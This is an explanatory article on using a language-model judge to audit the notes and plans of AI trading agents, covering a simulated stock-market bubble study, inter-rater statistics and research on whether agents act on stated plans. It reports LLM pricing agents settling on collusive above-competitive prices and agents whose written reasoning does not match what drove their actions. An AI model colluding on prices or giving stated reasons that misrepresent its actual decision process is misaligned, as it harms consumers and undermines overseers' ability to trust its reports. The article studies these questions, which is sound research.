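# Auditing the stated reasoning of AI agents with a language-model judge

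## What it means to audit an agent's stated reasoning

An audit of stated reasoning is a systematic reading of what an AI agent writes about its own decisions, including its plans, the lessons it records and the reasons it gives. A second language model, called the judge, usually does the reading. It scores each text on a list of mechanisms, which are named patterns of reasoning or behaviour such as loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains). Researchers then use the scores to explain what the agents did. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) scored the notes of AI traders in a simulated stock market on twenty such mechanisms, and concluded from the scores that the traders often bought into price bubbles knowingly.

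Stated reasoning appeals to economists because when they study human traders, they see the orders but have to guess at the thinking behind them. When the traders are language models, the experimenter can ask every trader to write down its reasoning in every round, and keep all of it. It is much harder to establish whether the written reasoning is what actually led to the orders.

### Why agents keep notes

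A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. A language-model agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly and turns its replies into actions, such as setting a price or placing an order. The model has no memory of earlier calls. If an agent tries a high price in one period and loses customers, the model has that information in the next period only if the program includes it in the new prompt.

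Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, faced this problem when they built agents to set prices for competing firms. In their main experiment, two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit set prices against each other for 300 periods, and prices settled above the level that competition should produce. Each period's prompt contained the agent's goal, its production cost, the market history of the last 100 periods and the contents of two files. PLANS.txt held the pricing strategies to test next, and INSIGHTS.txt held what the agent had learned about pricing so far. The model filled in a template with its observations and thoughts, then new text for each file, and finally a price. The program replaced the old notes with the new ones and pasted them into the next period's prompt. Any notes the model didn't copy forward were lost, and the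 prompt included a warning about this.

The notes affected performance. In a simpler test with a single seller, Fish and colleagues ran the agent twelve times under each of four conditions. All twelve runs found the profit-maximising price with both files intact, but only six did when both files were blanked between periods. Eleven runs succeeded with only the plans blanked and twelve with only the insights blanked, differences too small to mean anything with twelve runs per condition. The model still wrote both notes in every condition, so the harm came from being unable to read them later, not from losing the chance to think on paper. This is decent evidence that the notes as a whole influence the agent's behaviour, but it is little evidence about whether any particular sentence in them influences any particular price.

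*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) then used the two files, with nearly the same descriptions, in a market where agents trade a share whose fair value stays at 14 units of cash. It added a reflection that each agent wrote after three practice rounds and could read, but not change, for the rest of the session. It also described the notes as a way to see how the agents view the market, which is a second purpose alongside memory. Ouyang and Sui adapted this market, kept both files and made the notes a main object of study.

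Memory of some kind has since become a standard part of language-model agents, as Fish and colleagues point out, so agents now produce this sort of text well outside economics experiments. The plans from the two-firm pricing runs alone contained 88,419 sentences. The practical reason to use a language-model judge is that few research teams will read that much text closely, and fewer will read it twice to check their own work.

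Where the notes appear in a reply affects what a score can mean. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, and each word depends on the words before it. In the pricing template, the notes come before the price, so they can influence it. Ouyang and Sui's main text also puts the notes before the forecasts and orders, but the reply format in their appendix starts with a short market analysis and strategy, followed by the forecasts, the orders and finally the two notes. If the agents followed the appendix format, a note could not have influenced the order in the same reply, but it could have influenced the next round's order, because it returns in the next prompt.

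### Three questions behind one score

Suppose a judge gives a trader's note a score of 0.8 for the disposition effect, the tendency to sell holdings that have gained in value and keep those that have lost. It is tempting to conclude that the trader has this tendency. Getting there from the score takes answers to three questions:

- What does the agent's note actually state?
- Did the judge read the note correctly?
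- Does the note reflect what produced the trade?

A judge can attribute a motive to an agent that the agent did not state. In an invented example, an agent bought shares at 15, the market price is now 18, and the fair value is 14. The agent sells two shares and writes, "Sold two shares at 18 because the price is well above fair value." This note gives valuation as the reason and mentions neither the purchase price nor a gain. But the judge treats any sale at a high price as profit-taking, so it gives the note 0.8 for the disposition effect.

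The experimenter then replays the same round many times with one line of the prompt changed, so that the agent appears to have bought at 20 instead of 15. The market price and the fair value are the same as before, so a trader who reasoned the way the note describes would still sell. This agent keeps its shares in nearly every replay, which shows that the purchase price determined its decision even though the note didn't mention it.

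So the note contains no disposition effect, but the judge mistakenly reports one, and the agent happens to have one. A researcher would find the judge accurate when checking its score against the agent's trading, but wrong when checking it against a careful human reading of the note. Both checks test something real, but neither can replace the other.

Published work does not always keep these questions separate. Ouyang and Sui write that the notes let them "directly observe" how agents form expectations and turn them into strategies, which assumes the third question is settled. Their main support is that the notes predict the agents' forecasts and orders. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the invented case a note about overpricing would also predict the sale. Fish and colleagues are more cautious. They cite several papers on the danger of taking an AI system's explanations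 at face value, so they also replaced agents' notes and measured how prices responded.

### The same problem in people

Psychologists argued over a very similar question decades earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) proposed that people who explain their choices often have no access to the process behind them. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer brought it up. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people base their explanations on a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice. In another study, readers said that certain passages had strengthened the emotional effect of an extract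 from a novel, although cutting those passages made no measurable difference. People who read the extract without the passages predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group reported, which suggests that both groups were drawing on a common theory. On this view, reports will sometimes be correct, when the real cause is also conspicuous and plausible, but a correct report is not evidence that the person identified the cause by introspection.

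Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that many of these failures came from asking the wrong kind of question. In their model, people can report what they were attending to while they worked, provided they speak at the time or very soon after. They have to infer an answer if the question is about something they never attended to, comes too late, or asks for a general account of many trials. A shopper who paid no attention to position, for example, has no memory of it to report. When people state their rule as they work, their behaviour can match it very closely. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They also repeat an older caution that such reports are fairly reliable about what they include but much less so about what they omit. For an auditor, a score of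 zero for some mechanism is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism played no part. The dispute was never fully settled, and recent experiments have found that people are often quite accurate about how they weighed the options in a choice.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The pessimistic half applies fairly easily. Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that the models' training text includes finance textbooks and descriptions of behavioural biases, so a model can give a plausible reason for almost any trade, whatever produced the trade. The optimistic half relies on a theory of human short-term memory, which has no obvious equivalent in a language model. The closest is the text in the prompt, which feeds into the next reply, but the computation in between leaves no written record of its own. The advice about timing still seems worth keeping, because a plan that an agent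 writes before it acts is more likely to have helped cause the action than a lesson it writes afterwards.

### Terms of measurement

Faithfulness is how closely an agent's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its action. It is a property of the agent and its text, so a better judge cannot improve it.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring of the same text gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. A judge can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. For example, the judge in the trading example might give the same mistaken 0.8 every time it scored that note. Validity also depends on what the score is claimed to measure. A score may be a valid measure of momentum talk in a note (arguments for buying because the price has been rising) but a poor measure of whether the agent trades on momentum.

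Two further terms describe a judge's errors when the right answers are known or assumed. Sensitivity is the share of texts containing a mechanism that the judge labels as containing it. Specificity is the share of texts without the mechanism that the judge labels as lacking it. The two can differ widely. For example, a judge that labels every text as lacking loss aversion has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero for that mechanism.

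Often nobody knows the right answers, and researchers compare two coders instead, either two people or a person and a judge. The simplest measure is the percentage of texts on which they agree, but that number flatters coders whenever a mechanism is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random, using each label at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

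Take 100 notes and two coders who each find loss aversion in 10 of them. They agree on 90 notes.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: absent | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

By chance, both coders would mark a note "present" 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time and "absent" 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each coder had found the mechanism in half the notes, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

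As the table shows, the lower figure arises because most of the agreement is on notes where neither coder found loss aversion. At least one coder found it in 15 notes, and they agreed on only 5 of those. If coder A is the human reference and coder B the judge, the judge's specificity is 94% (85 of 90), but its sensitivity is only 50% (5 of 10). A judge that marked every note "absent" would also agree with coder A on 90 of the 100 notes, but its kappa would be zero. For rare mechanisms, then, 90% agreement is almost uninformative unless it is reported with kappa, or with sensitivity and specificity.

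Kappa in this form also needs labels, but a judge like the one Ouyang and Sui used gives scores between 0 and 1. So somebody has to choose a cut-off above which a mechanism counts as present, and different cut-offs can give different kappas from the same scores.

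## How the audit is done: twenty mechanisms scored in a simulated stock market

Ouyang and Sui draw their conclusion about bubbles by comparing the judge's scores in rounds when the share was overpriced with its scores in other rounds. The design of the market, the prompt and the comparison all affect what the final numbers mean.

### The market

The traders run on fourteen language models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In some markets all traders use the same model. Others mix models, and Ouyang and Sui call these "battle royale" markets. After three practice rounds, each market lasts 20 rounds, compared with 30 in the version Henning and colleagues ran.

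A trader can hold cash, which earns 5% interest per round, or shares, which pay a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability. At the end of round 20, the program buys back every share for 14. In each round a trader sees its holdings, its recent trades, the last three rounds of market history and its own two notes. It then submits orders, each with a quantity and a limit price (the most it will pay or the least it will accept). It also forecasts the price for the current round and for two, five and ten rounds ahead, and earns 5 units of cash for each forecast that falls within 2.5 units of the actual price. The program collects all the orders and executes the trades at a single price. Traders cannot borrow money or sell shares they do not own.

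The fundamental value of the share is what its future payments are worth to somebody who could hold cash instead. The average dividend is 0.7 and cash earns 5%, so this value is 0.7/0.05 = 14. The buy-back price, also 14, keeps the value constant through the last round. A trader who pays 14 in round 20 receives an average dividend of 0.7 and then 14 from the buy-back, for a total of 14.7, the same as from holding 14 in cash. The same calculation works for every earlier round. Henning and colleagues like this design because the value never changes, so anyone can tell from the price alone whether the share is overpriced.

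Ouyang and Sui's instructions show traders the division and state that the fundamental value is exactly 14 at all times, whereas the instructions in the earlier version gave only the numbers needed to calculate it. After the practice rounds, Ouyang and Sui also ask each trader whether it bought above the fundamental value or sold below it, and have it write rules for itself in its insights. The insights therefore start with valuation as a theme, although traders can rewrite them later.

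Prices rose above 14 anyway. The average price across all the markets climbed in the early rounds and then fell back, but mispricing varied widely between models. Ouyang and Sui measure it by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the price and 14. The error was 0.001 in markets of DeepSeek V3 traders and 113.8 in markets of Llama 3.1 70B traders, where prices were typically about 11 units away from 14. It was only 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model from the same family.

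The errors seem to depend on the set-up as well as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had errors of 0.5 and 0.8 in Henning and colleagues' markets, but 18 and 28 in Ouyang and Sui's, even though the dividends, interest rate and buy-back price were the same. Henning and colleagues also ran nineteen markets with human traders, and the average price in those had an error of about 430.

Ouyang and Sui found two habits in the orders and forecasts that are also seen in human investors. Traders whose shares had gained in value were about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers, which is the disposition effect. Traders also extrapolated from recent returns: if the return in the latest round was 10 percentage points higher, their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds was about 4 points higher. Ouyang and Sui used the audit to look for the reasoning behind behaviour like this,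 and behind the bubbles in particular. The earlier evidence that the notes predict forecasts and orders came from a separate count of buying and selling words, not from the judge.

Ouyang and Sui count any round with a price above 14 as a bubble round. This is a very low bar, because a price of 15 qualifies as much as a price of 30, and one round is enough. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a much stricter rule in a related experiment, where six language models forecast the price of a share worth 60 and the forecasts determined the price. They required a price above five times the fundamental value for at least three periods in a row. In Ouyang and Sui's market, that would mean a price above 70. Saxena and colleagues also tried thresholds from three to seven times the value and classified nearly the same runs as bubbles each time, because prices tended either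 to stay fairly close to 60 or to rise sharply towards the upper limit of 1,000. Many of Ouyang and Sui's models produced prices that were typically within a few units of 14, so a stricter rule would probably reclassify many rounds.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge is a model from DeepSeek, whose models are also among the traders. For each trader in each round, Ouyang and Sui send it a prompt that opens with the statement that it is auditing trading agents for behavioural biases. The prompt then supplies:

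- an identifier for the trader, the round number and the type of market
- the price and fundamental value, and recent returns
- the text of the trader's plans and insights

It has no entry for the trader's orders or forecasts, or for the price the trader paid for its shares.

Most of the rest of the prompt is the taxonomy. Each of the twenty entries has a one-sentence definition, three to five labels, and a scoring rule. For every mechanism, the judge returns the label that fits best, exact quotations from the notes as evidence (or an empty list if there are none), its confidence from 0 to 1, and a mechanism score from 0 to 1. It can add a comment of up to 25 words.

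Confidence is separate from the score, so the judge should return a herding score of 0 with a confidence close to 1 when a note clearly contains no herding. For nearly all the mechanisms, the rules describe only what earns 0, 0.5 and 1, but Ouyang and Sui treat the score as continuous, so the judge can return 0.7 for a note that seems to fall between two descriptions.

The prompt includes a sample reply for the disposition effect. As evidence, the reply quotes a trader saying it will lock in its profits now. The label is "profit-locking tendency", with a confidence of 0.8 and a score of 0.5. According to the comment, the trader takes profits but shows no clear pattern of holding on to losing shares.

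After the twenty assessments, the judge adds a summary of the main biases it found, whether the trader was aware of a bubble, and how the trader acted on that awareness (for example, by exploiting the bubble). Ouyang and Sui report only the mechanism scores. The printed prompt contains both notes and specifies one set of twenty scores, but the results list separate scores for plans and insights, so it is not entirely clear how they obtained them. Perhaps the judge scored each note in a separate call.

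Saxena and colleagues used a much simpler audit. They had each agent write a justification before its forecast, then asked a judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, two yes-or-no questions about the justification. They first asked whether the agent clearly and explicitly used non-linear extrapolation, for example by fitting an exponential curve to past prices. They also asked whether it clearly and explicitly anchored its forecast to what it considered the fundamental price, even if it had the wrong value in mind. The prompts contained the justification and, for the second question, the correct value of 60, but no market prices. Two answers give much less detail than twenty scores, but a "yes" is easier to interpret than a 0.6.

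### The taxonomy

Ouyang and Sui drew the mechanisms from academic work on bubbles and investor behaviour and sorted them into eight categories. "Resale speculation" in the table is the mechanism they call a rational speculative bubble.

| Category | Mechanism | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Rational bubble theories | Resale speculation | Expecting to resell the share to later buyers at a higher price |
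| | Synchronisation risk | Delaying action because it is uncertain when others will leave the market |
| | Asymmetric information | Believing that one knows more than other traders |
| Extrapolation and expectations | Anchoring versus extrapolation | Forecasting from the fundamental value or from past trends |
| | Diagnostic expectations | Overreacting to striking recent signals |
| | Wavering | Alternating between trend signals and value signals |
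| Trading biases | Disposition effect | Selling winners too early and holding losers too long |
| | Momentum versus newswatching | Following price trends or following news about fundamentals |
| | Feedback trading | Trading on past price changes with no fundamental justification |
| Confidence and attribution | Overconfidence | Excessive certainty about one's own judgement or ability |
| | Self-attribution bias | Crediting success to skill and blaming failure on outside factors |
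| Social and herding dynamics | Herding | Following the crowd or fearing to miss out |
| | Disagreement | Recognising that traders hold different views of the value |
| Heuristics | Representativeness | Matching the situation to past patterns or bubbles |
| | New-era thinking | Believing that this time is different |
| | Availability bias | Overweighting vivid events and ignoring base rates |
| Risk perception | Limited arbitrage awareness | Recognising that traders may be unable to correct a wrong price, for example for lack of capital |
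| | Loss aversion | Reacting more strongly to losses than to gains |
| Narrative and sentiment | Narrative tone | Using exuberant or cautionary language |
| | Statistical testing | Using a formal test or a rule of thumb to detect a bubble |

The judge does more than look for biases, since some of these entries are sensible things for a trader to write. A high score can also mean opposite things on different scales. A trader who reasons entirely from the value of 14 scores 1 for anchoring, while one who only projects the trend scores 0 for anchoring and 1 for momentum.

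The full scoring rules for five of the mechanisms are as follows.

| Mechanism | Score of 1.0 | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale speculation | Explicit expectation of resale | Hint of it | None | Aware of resale logic; ignores resale logic; unclear |
| Momentum | Momentum | Hybrid | Newswatcher | Momentum; newswatcher; hybrid; unobserved |
| Anchoring | Fundamental anchor | Recognises overvaluation | Pure extrapolation | Pure extrapolation; recognises overvaluation; fundamental anchor; unobserved |
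| Disposition effect | Clear disposition pattern | Profit-locking | Rational | Holds losers and sells winners; profit-locking tendency; loss-averse holding; a label for rational behaviour |
| Statistical testing | Formal test | Rule-of-thumb threshold | None | Formal test; heuristic threshold; no test |

Resale speculation needs some explanation, because Ouyang and Sui's main conclusion depends on it. A trader who pays 18 for a share worth 14 can still make money if somebody pays enough for it later. Suppose the trader buys in round 9 and sells in round 15. It gives up six rounds of interest on 18 units of cash, and collects six dividends instead. On average, it breaks even if the resale price is

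14 + (18 − 14) × 1.05⁶ ≈ 19.4

The overpayment of 4 has to grow by 5% per round. Saxena and colleagues use the same formula to describe a rational bubble. In such a bubble, everybody expects the overpricing to grow at the interest rate, and they are right to hold the share as long as it does.

Such a bubble could not occur in Ouyang and Sui's market if all the traders reasoned perfectly and knew that the others did too. Nobody should pay more than 14 in round 20, because the share will then fetch only 14. So nobody should pay more than 14 in round 19 in the hope of reselling, and the same logic applies back to round 1. A trader who buys at 18 to resell is therefore betting that somebody else will misjudge the share or make the same bet later. The judge's definition includes the popular name for this idea, the greater fool theory.

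### Scoring one plan

A trader might write this plan in round 9, when the price is 18: "Price is still rising. Buy now, sell by round 15."

Momentum is the easy one to score. The only reason the trader gives for buying is that the price is rising, and the plan doesn't mention dividends, interest or value. Under the rule, the plan scores 1.0 for momentum, with its first sentence as evidence.

The rule does not fully determine the score for resale speculation. The trader clearly intends to sell, so a score of 0 would be hard to defend. But the definition requires an expectation of selling at a higher price, which the plan does not quite state, although "still rising" suggests it. One reader would call this explicit and give it 1.0, while another would call it a hint and give it 0.5.

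Anchoring is even harder to score. Taken literally, the plan is pure extrapolation and scores 0, because the trader mentions neither the value of 14 nor any overpricing. But a trader who plans to be out of the market five rounds before the end may well know that the price has to fall. The judge's prompt also gives the price as 18 and the value as 14. If the judge infers that the trader recognises the overvaluation, the score is 0.5. The judge could also label the plan "unobserved" because it is too short to tell. The rule has no number for that label, so the judge would have to choose one itself.

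One judge might return 1.0 for resale speculation, 1.0 for momentum and 0 for anchoring, and another might return 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Both sets of scores are defensible, but the first describes a trader who is following a trend, expects to find a buyer and may have forgotten about the share's value, while the second describes one who knows the share is overpriced.

A slightly longer plan would settle some of this. Suppose the trader had written, "At 18 the price is well above 14, but it is still rising. Buy now and sell to later buyers at 20 or more by round 15." Scores of 1.0 for resale speculation and 0.5 for anchoring would then follow directly from the rules. But the momentum score would become debatable, because the trader mentions the fundamental value and then trades on the trend anyway, which could count as momentum (1.0) or as a hybrid (0.5).

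### From scores to findings

Ouyang and Sui reason that if a mechanism drives bubbles, it should be more prominent in the notes from bubble rounds. They therefore compare each mechanism's average score in bubble rounds with its average in other rounds, separately for plans and insights.

Comparing raw averages could be badly misleading. Suppose trader A writes about momentum constantly and is in an inflated market, while trader B seldom mentions it and is in a calm one. A's momentum scores average 0.8 in its 18 bubble rounds and 0.7 in its 2 other rounds. B's average 0.2 in its 2 bubble rounds and 0.1 in its 18 others. Pooling all these rounds gives an average of 0.74 in bubble rounds and 0.16 in the rest, a difference of 0.58, even though the difference for each trader is only 0.1. Most of the 0.58 arises because A, who always scores high, supplies most of the bubble rounds.

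Ouyang and Sui deal with this by using fixed effects, which are separate baselines that a regression estimates for each member of a group. In its standard form, a regression for one mechanism looks like this:

score = b × bubble + agent effect + round effect + simulation effect + error

Here "bubble" is 1 if the price is above 14 and 0 otherwise, and b is the difference the researchers want to estimate. The agent effects give each trader its own baseline, which would reduce the difference in the example from 0.58 to 0.1. The round effects do the same for each round number. For example, traders may write more about the buy-back as the end approaches, and prices also tend to fall back late in the session. Without round effects, one could be mistaken for a consequence of the other. The simulation effects give each run of the market its own baseline, which removes the influence of anything that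 stays constant during the run, such as the mix of models.

A run in which the price never rises above 14 has no bubble rounds to compare with the others, so it contributes almost nothing to b. The same is true of a run in which the price stays above 14 throughout. The results therefore come mainly from markets where the price crossed 14, and the steadiest traders, such as DeepSeek V3 in markets where it is the only model, have little influence on them.

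Fixed effects also cannot remove anything that changes from round to round along with the price. The price usually gets above 14 by rising, so traders in a bubble round have often just seen it rise and have more of a trend to write about. A higher momentum score in bubble rounds could mean that momentum reasoning pushed the price up, that a rising price led to momentum reasoning, or both. Ouyang and Sui study cause separately, using prompts that encourage or discourage individual mechanisms.

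The table gives their estimates of b for eleven of the twenty mechanisms. A positive number means a higher score in bubble rounds.

| Mechanism | Insights | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Resale speculation | +0.213 | +0.204 |
| Momentum | +0.181 | +0.183 |
| Statistical testing | +0.094 | +0.034 |
| Disposition effect | +0.060 | +0.018 |
| Synchronisation risk | +0.047 | +0.040 |
| Disagreement | +0.038 | +0.078 |
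| New-era thinking | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Anchoring | −0.018 | −0.073 |
| Narrative tone | −0.028 | +0.070 |
| Limited arbitrage awareness | −0.032 | +0.038 |
| Loss aversion | −0.038 | 0.000 |

Resale speculation and momentum stand out in both notes. A hint of resale reasoning scores 0.5 and an explicit statement scores 1, so a difference of 0.213 would result if about 43% of the notes moved up by 0.5, or if 21% went from no resale reasoning to an explicit statement of it. Most of the other differences are small. Ouyang and Sui have tens of thousands of observations, so even the 0.011 difference for representativeness in insights has a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 6.7. The size of a difference is therefore a better guide here than its statistical significance.

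The zero for new-era thinking is interesting because the belief that "this time is different" features in many accounts of historical bubbles. Ouyang and Sui's table has no t-value for this mechanism in the insights, which suggests that the judge gave every note the same score, presumably 0. These traders seem to have joined bubbles without claiming that the old rules of valuation had stopped applying, which would have been hard to claim about a share with a guaranteed buy-back price.

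Ouyang and Sui read the fall in anchoring as a sign that traders abandon the fundamental value during bubbles. The evidence is stronger in the plans than in the insights, where anchoring falls by only 0.018. Statistical testing rises in the insights, by more than any other mechanism except resale speculation and momentum. A trader can earn half marks for it by comparing the price with a rule-of-thumb threshold. Perhaps the traders kept the value of 14 in their insights, where the practice reflection had encouraged them to put it, while their plans followed the trend.

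Saxena and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern with their two questions. They looked only at the early part of each run, up to the first price peak or period 12. In runs that produced a bubble, a high share of forecasts used non-linear extrapolation and few were anchored to a fundamental value. GPT-4.1 was an exception. Its justifications often used non-linear methods and rarely mentioned the fundamental value, but it never produced a bubble. Saxena and colleagues explain that it toned down the forecasts themselves, so its extrapolation was close to linear in practice.

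Their agents had to calculate the fundamental value, so those who didn't mention it may not have known it. Ouyang and Sui gave their traders the value in the instructions, and they go further in their conclusion, describing the bubbles as mainly the product of "conscious speculation" and momentum chasing. They say the traders are often well aware that the share is overpriced but buy it anyway, betting that they can sell in time, much as human investors did in past bubbles. The higher scores for synchronisation risk fit this account, since they suggest that the traders were thinking about when others would sell.

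The traders had the information they needed to know that the share was overpriced, but it is less certain that they were using it when they decided to buy. A trader can expect to resell at a higher price without thinking that the current price is too high, so the resale score is only indirect evidence of awareness. The judge's summary includes a direct answer on whether each trader was aware of a bubble, but Ouyang and Sui report no figures for it. They also report only the differences in scores between bubble rounds and other rounds, not the average scores. A difference of 0.213 could be a rise from 0.05 to about 0.26, or from 0.60 to about 0.81. "Often" would be a fair description of the second case but would probably overstate the first.

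## Whether stated reasoning predicts what agents do

Before turning to the judge's scores, Ouyang and Sui test whether the traders' notes help predict their trades, which empty talk should not do. They treat the result as validation of the reasoning text as a whole. A program counts the buying and selling words in each note and scores the note 1 if there are more buying words, −1 if there are more selling words, and 0 if the counts are equal. They then estimate how well this score predicts the trader's forecasts and its orders in the next round.

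### The keyword test

The table gives the main estimates. The forecasts are expected returns, apparently in percentage points.

| What the notes predict | Note | With agent effects only | With round and simulation effects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net buying in the next round | Plans | 0.205 | 0.202 |
| | Insights | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| Forecast for the next round | Plans | 0.404 | 0.103 |
| | Insights | 0.855 | 0.449 |
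| Forecast over ten rounds | Plans | 2.914 | 1.672 |
| | Insights | 4.565 | 2.805 |

The first row means that a trader is about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer after a plan that leans towards buying than after a neutral one. The gap between a buying plan and a selling plan is twice that, or about 41 points. The two buying estimates come from 68,739 observations and hardly change when the extra effects are added, so the link between the notes and the direction of trading is robust.

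The plans' predictive power is also limited. The regression with plans explains about 55% of the variation in net buying, but a similar regression that replaces the traders' notes with their current-round forecasts explains nearly 52%. Both include a separate baseline for each trader, so most of the explained variation probably comes from differences between traders, some of whom buy in most rounds while others seldom do.

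The link between plans and the next-round forecast falls from 0.404 to 0.103 once round and simulation effects are added, and the smaller figure is not statistically significant (t = 1.85). This is probably because traders in runs with rising prices both write more about buying and forecast higher returns. In the first estimate, this pattern appears as a link between a trader's text and its beliefs, but the added effects mostly remove it. Insights keep about half of their predictive power, and both plans and insights still predict the ten-round forecast. Ouyang and Sui cite only the larger next-round figures in their discussion.

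A bigger problem for the audit is that the test covers only the direction of trading. One trader might write, "Buy, because 12 is below the fundamental value," and another, "Buy, because the price keeps rising." Both notes count as 1, but the judge should score the first high for anchoring and low for momentum, and the second the reverse. The judge plays no part in the keyword results, so they would be the same even if it confused the two mechanisms, and its twenty mechanism scores are therefore untested.

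Testing a mechanism score requires looking at behaviour specific to that mechanism. For example, traders with high disposition-effect scores should be especially likely to sell shares that have risen. Ouyang and Sui could check whether the disposition effect they found in the orders grows with the score. A high momentum score should predict buying after a price rise rather than buying in general. Such results would be much less likely to arise by accident than a link between the word "buy" and buying.

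### What the order of writing implies

According to the main text of the trading study, the notes come before the orders, but according to the appendix, they come after. This discrepancy affects what the regressions can show about causation.

If the agent writes its notes before it places its order, the round 8 plan could influence the round 8 order, and the obvious test would be to compare the two. The buying regression instead pairs the round 8 plan with the round 9 order. By then the agent has read its old plan and written a new one, so any influence of the old plan has to pass through the new one or compete with it.

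If the notes come last, the round 8 plan may just be a justification for the round 8 order, but it can still influence the round 9 order. This fits the timing of the regression much better.

It is worse for the audit, though. In the appendix format, the agent has to write a strategy statement that sets out its planned orders and justifies their prices before it places them. The judge receives only the plans and insights, so its input would have left out the text most likely to have shaped the order in the same reply.

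The timing of the forecasts is harder to work out. According to the table notes, the agents made their forecasts and wrote their own notes at the end of the same round. If so, the format in the appendix would put the forecast first, and the agent could have written its note to agree with it. However, the traders never forecast exactly one round ahead, and the number of observations matches that for current-round forecasts elsewhere in the paper. Perhaps the "next-round" forecast comes from the following reply, which the agent writes after reading its notes.

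Ouyang and Sui conclude from the buying results that the text is a "primary, causal driver" of trading. The sequence of note and order doesn't support this by itself. A note has to come before an order to influence it, but the model might have placed the same order given the same prices and a different note, or no note.

### When the text names the action

Stated reasoning best predicts what an agent does when it names a specific action that the agent takes immediately. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gives an example from sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Agents from four model families wrote plans, and 80–93% of the plans named a dollar amount. The correlation between that amount and the actual bid was 0.97–0.99, and the average gap was $0.28–$0.82, depending on the model.

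These plans predict bids very well, but they are less useful for explaining why the bids were wrong. The largest errors came from 4,541 plans that never used the item's value as a reference point, and the bids that followed them averaged $4.84 too low. *Engineering Simplicity* stresses that these plans do not all make the same kind of mistake. An auditor could use such a plan to predict the bid to within a dollar and still not know why the agent chose that number.

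Agents follow longer plans much less closely. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on web browsing, software repair and household tasks in a simulated home. In one set-up, the model wrote a plan and then chose its actions one at a time, with the plan in view. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. The share of plans kept ranged from 12% to 68% across models and benchmarks, and generally fell as plans got longer. On one web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of its plans with fewer than four steps but only 6% of those with more than ten.

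This is a harsh standard, since one missed step fails the whole plan, and an agent that learns something new may be right to change course. But a trader's plan to buy now and sell by round 15 is more like these plans than like a single bid. The keyword test covers only the next round, so it cannot show whether traders who planned to sell in time tried to do so. This matters for the claim that traders ride bubbles knowingly, because a planned exit is a large part of that claim.

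The apparent gap between words and actions also depends heavily on how researchers extract the stated decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared language models' stated decisions with their moves in Texas Hold'em poker. One extraction method searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The other read a labelled line in which the agent gave its decision.

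| Model | Mismatch from free text | Mismatch from labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

The mismatch is more than ten times larger with the free-text method for both models. An agent may write that it could call but that raising is stronger, and a simple phrase search can easily pick the wrong option. The search also found no usable decision in about half of Haiku's replies.

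The keyword count in the trading study is also a free-text method. Unless the program handles negation, it counts "do not buy above 14" towards buying. Such random errors usually weaken a real association, so the coefficient of 0.205 may understate how well the plans indicate the direction of trading. Wang's labelled line, on the other hand, is in the same reply as the move, so near-perfect agreement between them shows that the agent can repeat its decision but not that it gave the real reasons for it.

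### When the text gives reasons

Wang therefore also checked whether the decision followed from the reasons. In a separate run, each agent had to state its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even on a call, the rule for choosing, and its decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at about 17%. It correctly stated that it should raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 5 points. But it then called, saying that its hand was only marginally strong.

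Haiku's decisions differed from a reference strategy 731 times, and 653 of those replies were complete enough to diagnose. About 38% of these errors came from bad estimates of the chance of winning, 33% came from misapplying the stated rule, and 29% were borderline cases. Of the misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution. Random arithmetic errors would have gone both ways, so something like a preference for caution seems to have overridden the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in only 8% of its diagnosable errors, so the pattern varies by model.

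In a mechanism audit, a judge that read Haiku's calculation could reasonably score it as disciplined, quantitative reasoning, and the stated decision would predict the move almost perfectly. Yet the calculation did not determine the decision, and a check on the direction of behaviour would never reveal this.

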